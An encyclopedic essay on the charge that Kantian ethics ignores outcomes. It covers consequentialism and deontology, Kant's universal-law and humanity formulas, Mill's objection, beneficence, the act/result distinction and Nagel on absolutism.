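# Kantian ethics and consequences: the charge that duty ignores outcomes, and the replies

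## What the charge says and which theories it concerns

A pacifist who believes that killing is always wrong refuses to fight an invading army, despite knowing that more people will die because of the refusal than would have died in the fighting.

Kantian ethics is the moral theory that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) set out in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and later works, together with the theories that others have built on it. Critics say that it tells people to do their duty whatever happens. This charge of indifference holds that Kantian ethics gives outcomes no weight, or too little, in settling what is right. Critics often use the pacifist as an example, though whether Kant's principles lead to pacifism is a separate question.

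### Consequentialism and deontology

The charge comes most naturally from consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of acts depends, directly or through rules, only on how good the results are. The best-known consequentialists are the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who took good results to be happiness and the absence of suffering, and counted everybody's happiness equally. Pettit, in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, says that consequentialism emerged as a general doctrine in the mid-twentieth century, when their view was generalised. A consequentialist need not think that happiness is the only good. David Cummiskey, in his entry for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), mentions fellowship, creativity, art and ecosystems as things that some consequentialists value for their own sake.

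Act consequentialists judge each act by whether its results are the best available. Rule consequentialists ask which code of rules would do the most good if nearly everyone internalized it, and call an act wrong if that code forbids it.

Consequentialists also have to say which results count. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If only actual results count, Alice acted wrongly, although nobody would blame her. According to Cummiskey, most consequentialists avoid this verdict by judging an act on what the agent could foresee. The usual measure is expected value, the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, in *Deontology*, borrow an example from Donald Regan in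 which one act has an even chance of producing ten units of good or none, while another is certain to produce nine. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a person should take the certain nine, even if the gamble would in fact have produced ten. So the complaint against the pacifist is about deaths the pacifist could foresee.

Deontologists hold that some acts are duties, and others wrong, for reasons other than the value of their results. Much of what they defend is ordinary morality. McNaughton and Rawling imagine someone who has promised to help Jane and then finds that the same help would do John more good; that person is still bound by the promise. Constraints are a more contested part of deontology. They are prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would bring about a better outcome, or fewer breaches of the same prohibition. *Are deontological constraints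 irrational?* describes a case in which a fault interferes with the live broadcast of a World Cup match to a billion spectators. Someone could force a worker to repair it, but the repair would kill the worker. An act utilitarian must approve of this if the spectators' total enjoyment is great enough, while most deontologists would refuse however great it was.

That case sets a life against entertainment, and many people will side with the deontologist without much thought. Siding with the deontologist is harder when there are lives on both sides. Suppose that Ann can stop Ben from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person herself. A consequentialist who thinks killings bad will tell her to do it, other things being equal, because one killing is better than two. The consequentialist is relying on an agent-neutral reason, which gives everyone the same aim, here that there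 be as few killings as possible. On this view, it makes no difference who does the good or the harm. Suppose Ben will produce no good if Ann produces ten units, but six units if she produces five. The consequentialist will tell her to produce five, because the total will then be eleven instead of ten. A deontologist will say that Ann also has an agent-relative reason, one that refers back to the person who has it. Her aim is that *she* not kill, just as Ben's should be that he not kill, and her aim stays the same even though he is about to fail in his.

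Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), report that many find a "narcissistic flavor" in views that rest on each agent's special concern with their own conduct. Such views seem to leave people free to keep their own conduct moral while the world gets much worse. Alexander and Moore do not think this makes the views a form of egoism, since the duties are largely duties to other people. But the worry explains much of the force of the pacifist case, where other people appear to suffer so that the pacifist can avoid doing wrong.

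### Kant among the deontologists

Kant is the most famous deontologist but not the only one, though critics sometimes write as if he were. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) thought that people have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, repay kindness, avoid harming others and promote the good. He held that when these conflict, a person has to weigh them by judgement, with no higher rule to settle the matter. Kant believed there was a higher rule, which he called the categorical imperative and stated in several ways. It is "categorical" because it binds people whatever they want.

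One formulation, a test of universal law, requires people to act only in ways that meet the condition that "I could also will that my maxim should become a universal law". A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it states what they will do, in what circumstances and for what end. Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton give its form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E" in *Kant's Moral Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). The intended result, E, is therefore part of what a Kantian assesses.

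Johnson and Cureton set out the test in four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts on it.
3. Ask whether such a world is even conceivable.
4. If it is, ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

Suppose someone wants to borrow money on a promise they do not mean to keep. If everyone made false promises whenever it benefited them, nobody would take anyone's word, so there would be no practice of promising for the borrower to exploit. The maxim therefore fails at the third step. A maxim of never helping others passes that step because a world without help is conceivable. But Kant thought that everyone wills their own happiness, and people who need one another's help to be happy cannot rationally will a world in which nobody gives it.

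The two failures give rise to different kinds of duty. Perfect duties, such as the duty never to make a lying promise, require or forbid definite acts. Imperfect duties require people to adopt an end, such as others' happiness, but leave them latitude in how to pursue it. A person must help others sometimes and to some extent, but may choose when and whom to help.

Another formulation of the categorical imperative, often called the humanity formula, is to "never treat humanity merely as a means, but always as an end-in-itself". Kant rules out using people as if they were tools, with no ends of their own that deserve respect. He does not rule out all use of other people, which is unavoidable and usually harmless. For example, a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but does the driver no wrong if they pay a fare the driver could agree to.

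Later deontologists have drawn on different parts of Kant's ethics. Those who start from the agent's own conduct cite his attention to maxims, and those who start from the rights of the victim cite the humanity formula. Contractualists, who look for principles that people could agree to or could not reasonably reject, cite the idea of a law that everyone could will. Some scholars doubt that Kant was a deontologist at all. Johnson and Cureton report that Barbara Herman has urged readers to "leave deontology behind" because she takes Kant's conception of practical reason to be itself a conception of value. An objection that succeeds against one of these theories may not apply to the others.

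### Three claims under one name

Critics who bring the charge of indifference may be attributing any of three claims to Kantians:

- (a) Outcomes have no moral importance.
- (b) A good person does not think about outcomes when deciding what to do.
- (c) No outcome can justify breaking certain duties.

These are quite different, but they are easy to confuse because the pacifist seems to illustrate all of them. Someone who thinks that nothing could justify a lie may still regard outcomes as very important and spend most of their time thinking about them.

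Hardly anyone defends the claim that outcomes have no moral importance. John Rawls, whose own theory was deontological, wrote that "all ethical doctrines worth our attention take consequences into account in judging rightness", and added that a view that ignored them "would simply be irrational, crazy". Reidy (2014), in *Deontological vs. teleological theories*, treats the first remark as central to how Rawls classifies moral theories. Rawls thought the real disagreement was about how the right relates to the good. Theories he calls teleological, such as utilitarianism, first define the good without reference to the right, and then define right acts as those that produce the most good. A deontologist rejects at least one of those steps, but can still care a great deal about what happens to people. Ross's list of duties includes one to promote the good, and Kant's includes one to further others'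 happiness. Alexander and Moore observe that many deontologists, given a simple choice between saving a few people and saving many, would save the many.

The claim about deciding has more support in Kant. He thought that an act has moral worth only when a person does it from duty, and Johnson and Cureton explain that people who act from duty are not moved by any prospective outcome, except where duty itself requires them to be. This exception is large, because someone who helps a stranger out of duty still has to work out what would help, and that means thinking about results. The claim confuses the reason a person cares about doing right with the facts they must consider to do it. Even so, it raises a concern that has made Kantians themselves uncomfortable. O'Neill (2004), in *Consequences for Non-consequentialists*, grants that non-consequentialists seem to overvalue inner states and undervalue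 actual results, though she also finds consequentialism "too fierce in its emphasis on success".

Consequentialists often advise people not to think about outcomes. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement, and Mill and the later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick said much the same about aiming at the general good. They offered a standard of rightness, which need not also be a method for making decisions. Sinnott-Armstrong compares this to golf, where the laws of motion govern the ball's flight but golfers do not calculate forces while planning a shot. Cummiskey imagines a gas that turns everyone who breathes it into a convinced deontologist. If people would do more good in that condition, consequentialists ought to release the gas. So a person's habit of not dwelling on results does not show which theory is true, or even which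 theory would support the habit.

The remaining claim is that no outcome can justify breaking certain duties. Alexander and Moore find it in the most familiar forms of deontology. Kant notoriously argued that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Many deontologists disagree with him. Ross holds that one duty can outweigh another, and others accept that a constraint may be broken when keeping it would lead to catastrophe. The encyclopedia entry *deontology* points out that "never lie", taken without exception, conflicts with other duties that deontologists recognise, such as protecting the innocent.

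### The charge as an argument

Set out in steps, the charge is short:

1. Kantians judge acts without regard to outcomes.
2. Outcomes matter to what is right.
3. So Kantian ethics is mistaken.

The conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same thing. The second premise is close to a truism as stated, which gives the argument much of its appeal. The first premise means something different under each of the three claims, so the second must change to match.

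If "without regard to outcomes" means that outcomes have no moral importance, the second premise can stand, but the first is very hard to defend, because Kant counts furthering other people's happiness among the duties. If the phrase means that a good person does not think about outcomes when deciding, the first premise is at best half true of Kant. It also no longer connects with the second premise, which concerns what makes acts right rather than what people should think about when deciding. To connect the premises, the critic would have to add that good people always deliberate about results, a claim that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied.

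The first premise is most plausible if it means that Kantians think certain acts are wrong whatever the outcome. This fairly describes Kant's view of lying, at least on the usual reading. But the second premise must then be that for every kind of act, however terrible, some outcome would be good enough, or some alternative bad enough, to make it right. This is not obviously true, since it covers torture and killing the innocent, and the humanity formula gives Kantians a reason to resist it. Kant holds that people have a dignity "beyond all price", and that the right response to it is to respect it, not to produce as much of it as possible. As the entry *deontology* remarks, nobody infers from the value of human life that the population should be as large as it can be. A critic can accept this and still reply that the lives in the pacifist's case already exist, that each of them has the same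 dignity, and that more of them will end if the pacifist stays at home.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, traced the considerable appeal of the critic's side to how people manage their own lives. A person sensibly accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and it can seem natural for a society to balance losses and gains across its members in the same way. Rawls thought this was a mistake because it treats many people as if they were one, though the person who bears the loss may never see the gain. But his objection is to the claim that the greatest total good always decides what is right. It does not show that a constraint must hold when keeping it would lead to disaster.

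Someone can therefore accept the strong version of the second premise without becoming a consequentialist. Ross could have accepted it, and so can any deontologist who allows exceptions for catastrophes. If the argument succeeds in this form, it refutes Kant's refusal to make exceptions but does not refute much of deontology. Consequentialists will want a stronger conclusion, because a deontologist who would permit a killing to save a city may still forbid Ann to kill one person to stop Ben from killing two. Consequentialists think this gives too little weight to the second life.

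## What Kant says about consequences

Critics who say that Kant ignores outcomes can quote him in support. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:394, meaning volume 4, page 394 of the standard German edition), he writes that a good will is good "not through what it effects or accomplishes" but only through its willing, in Allen Wood's translation. Even if bad luck kept such a will from achieving anything, it would still "shine like a jewel for itself", and its usefulness or uselessness would not change its worth. Kant admits there is something strange in this idea. In other passages, though, he expects people to think about outcomes a great deal.

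### The worth of a will

Kant argues that only a good will is good without limitation (4:393). Intelligence, courage and wealth are usually good, but they can make a bad person more dangerous. Even happiness is not always good, because an impartial observer could take no satisfaction in the unbroken happiness of someone with no trace of a good will. Kant says at 4:396 that a good will is the highest good, on which the value of other goods depends, but not "the single and entire good".

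Kant also says that a good will is "the summoning up of all the means" within the person's control, and not merely a wish. Someone who hopes that a drowning swimmer will survive, but leaves a rope lying on the bank, does not have a good will. If they throw the rope and it snaps, they may well have one, and the failure does not count against them. Most consequentialists would not blame them either, just as they would not blame Alice, who bought the bus ticket, for the crash.

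Kant then turns from wills to actions. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child he could easily cheat, because honest dealing is good for business (4:397). He does what duty requires, but the act has no moral worth because he does it for profit. Kant takes the same view of people who help others because they enjoy spreading happiness (4:398). Their conduct is right and deserves praise and encouragement, but it has moral worth only if they do it from duty. He concludes that an action's moral worth lies in its maxim and not in the effect the person expects, even when that effect is other people's happiness (4:399–401).

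Kant's account of moral worth does not settle which acts are permissible. The shopkeeper acts rightly in charging a fair price, whether from duty or for profit, so what gives an act moral worth cannot be what makes it permissible. A consequentialist could accept everything Kant says about the shopkeeper. If a doctor vaccinates a village only to win a promotion, a consequentialist will say that the doctor did the right thing, even if no one has reason to admire the doctor for it.

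Kant, however, moves from a claim about moral worth, that it lies in the form of the maxim, to a conclusion about the principle that determines which maxims are permissible. *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (2010) draws attention to this step. Kant argues at 4:402 that once a person sets aside every inclination and every hoped-for effect, only conformity to law as such is left to guide the will, so people must act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. But a person's reason for caring about doing right need not be what makes the act right. A woman may give money to famine relief because it is right, without wanting thanks or expecting to enjoy it, and may also believe that it is right because it will save lives. She is then acting from duty, even though she judges what is right by its results. Kant sets aside any principle that has to get its motive from an expected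 effect (4:401), but hers does not seem to be one of these, since her motive is that the gift is right. The passages about moral worth therefore leave open whether results decide which acts are right.

Kant makes another argument at 4:401, where he remarks that other causes could bring about all the effects of a good act, including other people's happiness, without the will of any rational being. Plumer (1991), in *Kant's Neglected Argument Against Consequentialism*, bases a short proof on this remark. If consequentialism were true, people in a natural paradise would have no obligation to be morally good. But people ought to be morally good no matter what, so consequentialism is false. Plumer thinks the argument is powerful, but finds that its first premise does not seem to survive one objection, that such a paradise is logically impossible. A consequentialist would also reply that people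 in a paradise would still have a duty not to spoil it.

### Ends, means and the happiness of others

A person who acts on a maxim is trying to bring something about, and so has to think about how to do it. Kant holds that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as they are rational, the indispensable means in their control (4:417). Finding those means takes ordinary knowledge. A physician needs to know what will cure a patient and a poisoner what will kill one, and Kant says that their instructions are equally good insofar as each achieves its purpose (4:415). Someone who acts from duty needs the same kind of knowledge.

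In the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant names two ends that everyone has a duty to adopt: their own perfection and the happiness of others (6:385). Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, stress that these can't be swapped for one's own happiness and the perfection of others. Kant thinks people have no duty to seek their own happiness, because they want it anyway, and no duty to perfect other adults, because adults can only do that for themselves. His duty to promote happiness is therefore narrower than the utilitarian's, which also counts the agent's own happiness.

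Kant's duty of beneficence, the duty to promote others' happiness, covers more than emergencies. He sometimes speaks of helping people "in need", but Baron and Fahmy argue that he also has in mind help with ordinary projects, since he describes the duty as one of making other people's ends one's own, provided those ends are not immoral (6:450). The recipient decides what belongs to their own happiness, and forcing a gift on a sane adult does them no good (6:454). But a benefactor may refuse to provide things they think will not make the recipient happy (6:388). Kant also worries about the side effects of charity. He says the rich should avoid appearing to put the poor in their debt and should give in secret if they can (6:453). He doubts whether their gifts "deserve to be called beneficence at all", since the inequality that makes them necessary is mostly the result of injustice (6:454).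 Following this advice requires paying attention to how help affects people.

Kant doubted that people are good at predicting what will make them happy. Someone who seeks wealth may get worry and envy with it, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. He says a person would have to know everything to be certain of choosing well (4:418). Philosophers have often read such remarks as the objection to consequentialism that nobody knows enough about the results of their acts to base duties on them. Sticker (2020), in *Kant, Eudaimonism, Act-Consequentialism and the Fact of Reason*, argues that Kant was instead opposing eudaimonism, the view that it is rational to do what morality commands because doing so contributes to one's own well-being. Kant's examples fit this reading, since they concern what will happen to the agent, and there is no sign that he had read Bentham.

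Kant mentions universal happiness once, at 5:36, but only to dismiss it because principles based on it would depend on experience and so lack necessity. Sticker points out that people's conflicting wants make it impossible for everyone to be completely happy, but do not prevent anyone from promoting happiness impartially, which is what consequentialists usually recommend. If the appeal to uncertainty worked, it would also count against the duty to further other people's happiness, because a person with that duty has to predict what will make others happy, and usually knows less about that than about their own case. Kant can reply that he commands people to pursue the end, not to succeed, but consequentialists who judge acts by expected value can say much the same.

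Kant thought happiness important. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he writes that "our well-being and woe count for a very great deal" when reason judges what to do, but adds that they are not all that counts (5:61). Walschots (2021), in *Kant and Consequentialism in Context*, quotes the passage to show that Kant never rejected judgements about well-being but made them subordinate to judgements about what is good or evil in itself.

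### The limits of the duty to help

Beneficence is a wide duty. Kant explains that the law prescribes a maxim and cannot specify precisely how a person should act on it or how much they should do (6:390). The natural reading is that nobody has to do as much good as possible. Baron and Fahmy note that the passage can also be read with the emphasis on "precisely", so that the law might give some indication of how much to do, but not an exact amount. Kant gives some support to a demanding view in the *Groundwork*, where he says that everyone should try to further the ends of others as much as they can (4:430).

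However much a wide duty requires, Baron and Fahmy say that a person may not break a perfect duty to fulfil it. Suppose someone borrows money by falsely promising to repay it, then gives the money to a hungry family. The duty of beneficence requires them to make other people's happiness one of their ends and to act on it, but it does not require them to take out this loan. So they would not fail in that duty by refusing to make the false promise, which wrongs the lender. Maxims for promoting happiness must themselves be fit to serve as universal laws (6:389), and people may not use someone merely as a means even to make others happy.

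This argument is convincing when there are other ways to help, but less so when only a false promise will save someone's life. The freedom to choose whom to help, and when, does nothing for the person who is about to die. Kantians will answer that nobody has a duty to do what they can do only by acting wrongly. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that the false promise is still wrong in this case, which the critic denies.

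Kant's definition of perfect duties does not settle the matter either. In the *Groundwork* he defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception "to the advantage of inclination" (4:421), but someone who makes a false promise to save a stranger's life need not be indulging an inclination. Baron and Fahmy would not base any argument on that definition, because Kant says there that he divides duties this way only to arrange his examples. In a notorious 1797 essay he did refuse to allow a lie that would save a life, but he needed further arguments to defend the refusal.

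### Two maxims as universal laws

The false promise and the refusal to help show most clearly how Kant treats results. He first asks whether a false promise is prudent (4:402), and here he reasons from consequences. The lie may cause more trouble than it saves, and once people stop trusting the liar, the loss may be worse than the original difficulty. A prudent person might therefore make a habit of honesty. But Kant says that being truthful from worry about these consequences is different from being truthful from duty, and he then tests the maxim another way.

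Using the version of the example at 4:422, Kant's test runs like this:

1. The borrower's maxim is to borrow money when in need of it, and to promise repayment while knowing that repayment will never come. The end is to get the money.
2. As a law of nature, everyone who believes they are in need does the same.
3. People would then laugh at such promises as "vain pretense".
4. The borrower's plan works only if the lender believes the promise. So the borrower cannot will both to get money in this way and to live under a law that makes it impossible to get money in this way.

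Kant says that the law would make impossible both the promise and the borrower's purpose in making it. If a promise requires another person's acceptance, there would be no promises in such a world. Even if people kept saying the words as an empty custom, the lender would keep the money. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception, because either way the maxim could not exist as a universal law. Kant adds that wrongdoers do not really want everyone to act as they do. They want the moral law to hold for other people but allow themselves an exception (4:424). The borrower, for example, relies on the honesty of others to make the lie believable.

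In the other example, a man who is doing well sees people in great hardship and decides that it is none of his business (4:423). He will not take anything from them or envy them, but he will not help them either. The human race could survive if everyone followed his maxim, and Kant thinks it would even do better than it does when people talk warmly about sympathy and cheat one another whenever they can. The maxim could therefore be a law of nature, and the contradiction is in willing it as one.

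Kant calls this a contradiction because he holds that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it. The man has ends of his own, and he may one day need the help of others to achieve them. He therefore wills that help be available to him, because he wills his ends, but he also wills that it not be, because he wills the law. Kant connects contradictions in conception with strict duties and contradictions in the will with wide ones (4:424).

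### Mill's objection

The most famous criticism of these examples is very brief. In the opening chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that even philosophers who think that they know moral principles without experience cannot do without utilitarian arguments, and he takes Kant as his illustration. Kant "fails, almost grotesquely", to find any contradiction in a world where everyone follows outrageously immoral rules. All he shows is that the consequences "would be such as no one would choose to incur". The objection has three steps:

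1. If Kant's test works by contradiction, it must be impossible for everyone to adopt an immoral rule.
2. It is not impossible. It would only have very bad results.
3. So it is the bad results that rule out the maxims in Kant's examples.

Walschots points out that Mill is not simply forgetting Kant's statement that a failed maxim is wrong "not for the sake of any disadvantage" to the agent or anyone else (4:403). Mill's point is that the test does not work as Kant describes it, and that a charitable reader should understand it as a test of consequences. Later in the book, Mill says Kant must mean that people should follow rules that all rational beings could adopt to the benefit of their collective interest. Two German critics had made almost the same complaint in 1786, within about a year of the *Groundwork*. Gottlob August Tittel called Kant's law "empty" and "sterile" unless one considered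 what would follow from it. Hermann Andreas Pistorius said that the false promise fails only because a general loss of trust would harm everyone, and that people know this from experience.

Pistorius was right that the test requires some knowledge of human beings. Someone who knew nothing about how people react to broken promises could not reach the third step of the example. So Kant exaggerates when he claims that a person can apply the test while "inexperienced in regard to the course of the world" (4:403). The claim is also hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that people need judgement "sharpened through experience" to apply moral laws (4:389). But the test uses facts about what would happen without judging whether it would be good. In the false promise example, it matters only that the lender would not lend, not whether this would be a bad thing.

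Changing the example shows that Kant's test differs from Mill's interpretation of it. Suppose that most loans in some country ruin the families who take them, so that everyone would be better off if nobody could borrow on a promise. On Mill's interpretation, the borrower's maxim now passes, because its universal adoption would do good. It still fails Kant's test, because the borrower wants the money and could not get it if everyone adopted the maxim. Mill is therefore wrong that only bad consequences could rule out the maxim.

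He has a better case about other immoral rules, such as killing a rival to get the rival's job. Unlike lying, killing does not depend on trust and would still work if everybody did it, so there seems to be no contradiction in conception. A Kantian can say that the killer could not will a law that would make his own life so insecure. But that is a contradiction in the will, which is supposed to create only wide duties, and the duty not to murder a rival should be as strict as any.

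Kantians can reply with the humanity formula, which Mill does not discuss. Kant applies it to the false promise at 4:429–430, and says that the lender could not possibly share the end for which the borrower is using him. The same is true of the rival, and we can see this without imagining a world of murderers. In a note to Kant's text, Wood observes that when Kant set out his whole system of ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he derived nearly all of them from the humanity formula. Wood thinks that the universal law test can disqualify particular maxims but, with one exception, cannot establish positive duties such as the duty to keep promises. This concedes part of what Mill said, but it does not make Kant a utilitarian.

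Wood's exception is the duty to help. Everyone pursues their own happiness and wants help with it, so morality can require them to pursue it on terms they could will for everyone. But the test also looks most like an appeal to consequences when it is applied to this duty. Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Walschots discusses alongside Mill, thought it was plain egoism. In his view, people choose a world with kindness in it because they expect to receive that kindness.

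The Kantian reply is that the man who refuses to help is inconsistent, whether or not he would be unhappy, because he wills his ends and so must will the means. This works well against someone who has forgotten that he might need help, but less well against someone who has thought about the risk and accepts it. Kant describes such people himself. One is cold towards the suffering of others because he bears his own patiently and expects them to do the same (4:398). In a note explaining why "do not do to others what you do not want done to yourself" cannot be the basis of morality, Kant also says that many people would gladly go without help if they did not have to give any (4:430). He does not seem to notice that these people might gladly will a universal law of not helping (4:423).

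A Kantian might say two things about them. The first is that the bargain is a bad one, because hardly anybody is strong or rich enough to be sure of never needing help. But a person who rejects the law for that reason is weighing outcomes, as Schopenhauer said. The second is that every human being has some ends they cannot give up, such as staying alive and being able to act, and that no rational person could will to be without help if these were at stake, however unlikely that might be. This argument avoids weighing outcomes, but it also narrows the duty, since it supports helping people to survive much better than it supports helping with their ordinary projects.

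The humanity formula again gives a more direct argument. Kant says that if other people are ends in themselves, their ends must as far as possible also be mine (4:430). This argument does not depend on what the agent would accept in exchange, so it also applies to the man who would rather do without help. The defence that the universal law test detects inconsistency and not bad results, then, succeeds for the false promise but only partly for the refusal to help.

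Kant himself answered his early critics differently. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that the law of nature in the test is only a "type", or model, of the moral law. Everyone knows that deceiving someone in secret won't necessarily lead everyone else to deceive, so fear of such a world cannot be their reason for being honest (5:69). Walschots considers this the nearest Kant came to a direct reply, and takes the point to be that his critics confused the model with the law. The reply works against anyone who thinks that people are honest because they fear starting a trend, but Mill did not think that. He wanted to know what could be wrong with the imagined world apart from its being bad for the people in it, and to answer him a Kantian has to identify the contradiction.

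Forschler argues in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”* that Kant's starting points don't require people to imagine such a world, only to accept that if a person's circumstances justify an act, they justify it for anyone else in the same circumstances. Forschler says that Kant's formula replaces this principle with a quite different requirement. The weaker principle rules out special pleading, but consequentialists accept it too. They can say that a lie which does more good than harm is right for anyone in that position, while knowing that few people will ever be in it. A Kantian needs the stronger requirement to rule out the lie, and so has to give a separate reason for that requirement.

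Mill's objection is hard to combine with the charge of indifference. If Mill is right that Kant relies on consequences without admitting it, Kant cannot be indifferent to them. The critic can say instead that Kant considers the wrong consequences, the imaginary results of everyone's lying rather than the actual results of this lie. That is a better complaint, and Kant indeed does not add up the good and harm an act will actually do when he decides whether its maxim is permissible.

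### Judging an act by how it turns out

In "Consequences in Kantian Ethics", Ermanno Bencivenga tries a different way of bringing actual results into Kant's ethics. He takes the case of Tuvia, a character in the film *Defiance* who has to choose between two courses of action. One must be right, but Tuvia can only hope he has chosen it, because he cannot know until the consequences have unfolded. Details that seemed unimportant at the time may turn out to be decisive. The rational policy is to imagine what might follow from each action, choose accordingly, and be modest about the choice. If Tuvia later finds that his character has improved, he has some reason to think he acted well.

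Samuel Kahn, in *A reply to Bencivenga, “Consequences in Kantian Ethics”*, objects that this reverses Kant's reasoning. Bencivenga relies on a passage in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* in which Kant says that people who see their conduct steadily improve may conjecture that their disposition has improved too (6:68). They draw a conclusion about their character from knowing that they have acted well, whereas Bencivenga has them start from their character. Kant also put the uncertainty in a different place. He thought that people are often mistaken about what their maxims are, but that even "the most common understanding" can tell whether a given maxim is fit to be a law (5:27). Kahn grants that Kant may have been wrong about both, but whether the act was permissible would still depend on whether Tuvia could will his maxim together with its universal law, and later events cannot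 change that.

Kahn's reading fits the texts much better. Bencivenga's also has a practical disadvantage, since people want to know what is right before they act. Consequentialists who judge acts by their foreseeable results avoid this problem, so even a reader who wants Kant to care more about consequences has little reason to read him as judging acts by their actual results.

But Kahn overstates the case when he says that, for Kant, a state of affairs is good only if the people who brought it about were following the right rules. If a man pulls a child out of a river for the reward, his act has no moral worth, but it would be odd to conclude that the child's survival is not good. The condition Kant places on happiness at 4:393 concerns whether the happy person has a good will, not who made them happy.

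Kahn thinks that consequences matter in Kant's ethics. The maxim of the false promise would make no sense if the borrower did not expect to get money from it. Results also change the situation in which people act next. If someone borrows a phone and accidentally breaks it, the accident does not obviously count against them, and Kant's separate rule about imputing consequences determines whether they must answer for it. But once they know the phone is broken, they need a maxim for dealing with its owner, and an acceptable one will presumably include paying for the damage.

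## The distinction between an act and its results

A Kantian who refuses to kill one person to save several will usually say that the killing would be something she did, whereas the other deaths would only happen as a result of her refusal. This answer depends on a distinction between an act and its results that is hard to draw. A sniper may move a finger, fire a rifle, kill a sentry and start a war, all with one movement of her hand. The sentry's death is a result of what she did if we describe her act as moving a finger, but part of what she did if we describe it as killing the sentry.

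### One event under many descriptions

People can stretch the description of an act to include its effects or shrink it to leave them out, which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg named the accordion effect. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, repeats Feinberg's example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. One can say that Peter's opening the door caused Paul's death, or simply that Peter killed Paul. Donald Davidson later put the principle more broadly: "an agent causes what his actions cause".

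Because the description of an act can be stretched to include its results (the "accordion effect"), a critic can argue that a ban on killing already depends on results. To kill is to cause a death, so anyone who forbids killing has counted one result. If twenty people die because a pacifist stays at home, the critic can then ask why we shouldn't also describe the refusal to fight as causing twenty deaths, and forbid it.

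Ordinary language limits this stretching. According to Fockner, Feinberg holds that it works only where there is a suitable verb, and that it often fails when the effect passes through another person. Causing someone to move a finger is not the same as moving their finger. If Ann refuses to kill one person and Ben then kills two, nobody would say that Ann killed two people. But facts about how verbs work don't by themselves provide a moral reason. In a dissertation on the subject, Arthur Ronald Miller argues that some redescriptions are true but misleading, and proposes five conditions that a correct one must meet. Descriptions that leave effects out can also be true but misleading. If Peter knew about Paul's weak heart and wanted him dead, "he opened a door" would be true, but nobody should accept it as an account of what he did.

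The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright draws the distinction more exactly in *Good and Action*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*. He defines the *result* of an act as the state of affairs that must obtain if someone has done the act. This connection is logical, since nobody has opened a window unless the window is open. The *consequences* are what the act then causes, such as a fall in the room's temperature. But von Wright adds that someone who opens a window to cool a room has also cooled the room, and the result of that act is the lower temperature, even though their hands do the same thing in both cases. Similarly, a death is the result of killing someone but a consequence of firing the gun. The distinction is therefore exact once someone has chosen a description of the act, but it does not determine which description to use.

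G. W. F. Hegel had raised this problem in section 118 of his *Philosophy of Right* (1820). He rejected as equally abstract the principle that people should disregard the consequences of their acts and the principle that they should judge acts by consequences alone. Some consequences, in his view, show what the act was, so the agent cannot disown them. Others come from outside interference and chance, and have nothing to do with the nature of the act. In the next section he mentions an arsonist who sets fire to one small piece of wood. Since fire spreads, the arsonist has done more than burn that piece. If a spectator breaks a leg running to see the blaze, that seems to be chance.

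Hegel's remark is a good objection to anyone who is indifferent to outcomes, because they could not even say what arson is. It is less helpful with the pacifist. The deaths that follow a refusal to fight are easy to foresee, unlike the broken leg, but they also depend on the invaders' decisions, whereas the spread of a fire does not depend on anyone else's decisions. Hegel thought that necessary and chance consequences turn into one another, and that anyone who acts has to accept this.

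### Nagel on absolutism

In *War and Massacre*, Thomas Nagel (1972) used the distinction to explain absolutism, the view that some constraints may never be broken, however bad the results of keeping them. He was writing during the Vietnam War and drew heavily on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had opposed Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr Truman's Degree*, Anscombe wrote that deliberately killing innocent people to achieve something else "is always murder". *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes her later, longer list of acts that the Hebrew-Christian tradition forbids "whatever consequences threaten", including treachery, vicarious punishment and making a false profession of faith.

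Nagel says that utilitarians are concerned first with what will happen, and absolutists with what they are doing. Absolutists can still hold that outcomes matter morally and that good people think about them, because he considers absolutism "a limitation on utilitarian reasoning, not ... a substitute for it". A general who will not starve a city into surrender still has to compare the remaining plans by how many people each would kill, and would be wrong to choose a worse one out of indifference.

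He then asks what an absolute prohibition could be about, and argues that it could not be about causing the death of an innocent person:

1. Suppose that it is always wrong to bring about an innocent person's death.
2. Sometimes an innocent person will die whatever the agent does, and the agent's choice settles only who it is. There may be too little medicine for everyone who needs it, or too few lifeboats.
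3. In such a situation everything the agent could do would be wrong.
4. So the prohibition must apply to something narrower than bringing about a death.

Nagel concludes that absolutists forbid doing certain things to people rather than bringing about certain results. A nurse who gives the only dose of a drug to one of two patients does not kill the other, even though the other dies because of her choice.

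The argument assumes that people can always avoid doing wrong. Nagel doubts this himself later in the essay, when he discusses extreme cases and says that a situation where every choice is wrong involves no contradiction. So he has not strictly shown that the broad prohibition is incoherent, though he has shown that nobody should want it, since it would condemn the nurse for doing her job when medicine ran short.

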